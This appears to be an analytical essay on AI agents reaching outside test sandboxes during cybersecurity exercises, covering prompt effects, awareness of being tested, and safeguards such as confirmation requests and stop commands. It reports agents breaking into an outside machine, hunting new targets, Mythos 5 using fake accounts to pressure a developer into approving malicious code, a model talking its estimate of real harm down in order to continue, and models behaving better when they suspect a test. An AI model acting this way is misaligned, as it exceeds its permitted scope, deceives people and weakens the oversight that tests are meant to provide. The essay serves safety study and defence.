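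The instructions mattered more than the pressure. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. An ordinary request for thoroughness can evidently help lead an agent to exceed its limits.

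Clear limits, by contrast, made agents less likely to reach outside the sandbox. When the prompt named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something the agent hadn't been given, the likelihood fell by 68 to 96% for every model. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also lowered the rate, by 7 to 33 percentage points.

### Does suspecting a test improve behaviour?

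How far these results apply outside the test depends on what the agents thought was happening. Siren makes them look safer than they are if they held back because they suspected that someone was watching, and more dangerous than they are if they reached outside because they thought nothing was real.

Oscar O'Rahilly told Wired that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. Anthropic's attempts to recreate the four incidents in simulation fit this. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of simulated runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so the results don't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

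In other tests, by contrast, some models behaved better when they were more aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test, and less when researchers added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

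The added line may have worked by telling the model what the test was for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. An agent has a reason to break in if it thinks the test measures its skill at doing so, and to hold back if it thinks the test measures restraint.

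This makes the good results from Siren's six rules harder to interpret. The rules set out an agent's limits, but they may also reveal what the test is about. If so, they could work less well in ordinary work.

This suspicion also makes progress between models hard to interpret. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an AI judge found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's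 report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

Testers can reduce the problem by staying closer to real work. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison does this after deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes doing it beforehand. Testers would take real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and see how the new model continues them.

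### Acting as though the situation is real

An agent that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test avoids both problems. Anthropic asks for this in Claude's constitution, the document it uses to shape its models' character. A passage that cheema quotes calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

The argument for this rule holds even if the agent thinks that the situation is probably a test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is real, breaking into it would do 1,000 units of harm if it is, and doing so gains 10 units either way. The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 units, so breaking in is 40 units worse on average than stopping, and it is worthwhile only if the chance that the system is real is below 1%.

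In one rerun, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated in 56% of cases, and it stopped or did less in only 7%.

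A calculation gives little protection if the agent can change the inputs until the answer lets it continue. This is a good reason for a firm rule. If an agent has seen serious signs that a system is real, it should act as though it is, even if it can think of an explanation that puts the probability of that below 1%.

One objection is that such an agent would be useless in honest simulations. Security researchers need agents that will attack practice systems, and an agent can rarely be certain that a practice system is isolated. Suppose one exercise in 1,000 is accidentally connected to a real system. Using the same figures, an agent that always proceeds gains 10,000 and does 1,000 of harm, while one that always refuses gains nothing, so refusing every exercise would be a bad policy.

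Instead of attacking or refusing, the agent can ask someone to confirm what it may do. If asking reduces its payoff by 1 and the answer is always right, an agent facing a 5% chance that the system is real can expect to gain 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5. That is nearly as good as knowing from the start that the system was simulated. In most exercises, the agent doesn't need to ask if the instructions list the permitted targets and it keeps to them.

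The question has to be specific. The people who wrote the prompts for the four exercises presumably believed that the models had no internet access, so they might have answered "Is this a simulation?" with a sincere but mistaken yes. "May I publish a package on PyPI?" would have been much more likely to make someone check. The answer also has to come from a person with the authority to give it, since anyone who wants an agent to do damage can tell it that it's only in a drill.

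Agents also need a way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into an outside organisation's machine. In another incident, an internal research model went looking for other targets after its own target shut down. When Anthropic reran that moment with a working way to end the task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns.

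eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires outside testers to verify isolation before every test, keep cybersecurity tests offline by default and clearly define what the models may access. These measures would make the confirmation an agent receives more trustworthy and limit the damage if the agent never asks for it.

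### When the wary agent works for an attacker

Wariness can also help an intruder's agent avoid the decoys that defenders rely on. Thinkst, a company that sells decoys, explains in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) that they work by exploiting what an attacker wants. Someone trying to get into a company's cloud account will find a key to it very hard to ignore. Thinkst adds that deception was one of the few defences OpenAI recommended at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. If developers train a model to recognise planted keys, it will recognise them whether it is working for an honest employee or a thief.

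An honest agent hardly needs this skill, because it already avoids using planted keys by staying within the limits of its task. An intruder gains nothing from such an agent. The intruder has no permission to use anything on the network, so the agent would have to refuse the whole job.

Developers can teach an agent to protect the user's money from deceptive lures, such as fake invoices, by checking account numbers before it pays. That habit would do little to help someone tell a decoy server from a real one.

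The separation isn't perfect. An agent that learns to check who would benefit from a payment might do the same with a conveniently placed key, and attackers can add their own knowledge of decoys to a prompt. Some honest users, such as red-teamers hired to test a company's defences, also need an agent that can spot decoys. Developers could offer that ability to customers whose work they have checked, without training it into every model they release.
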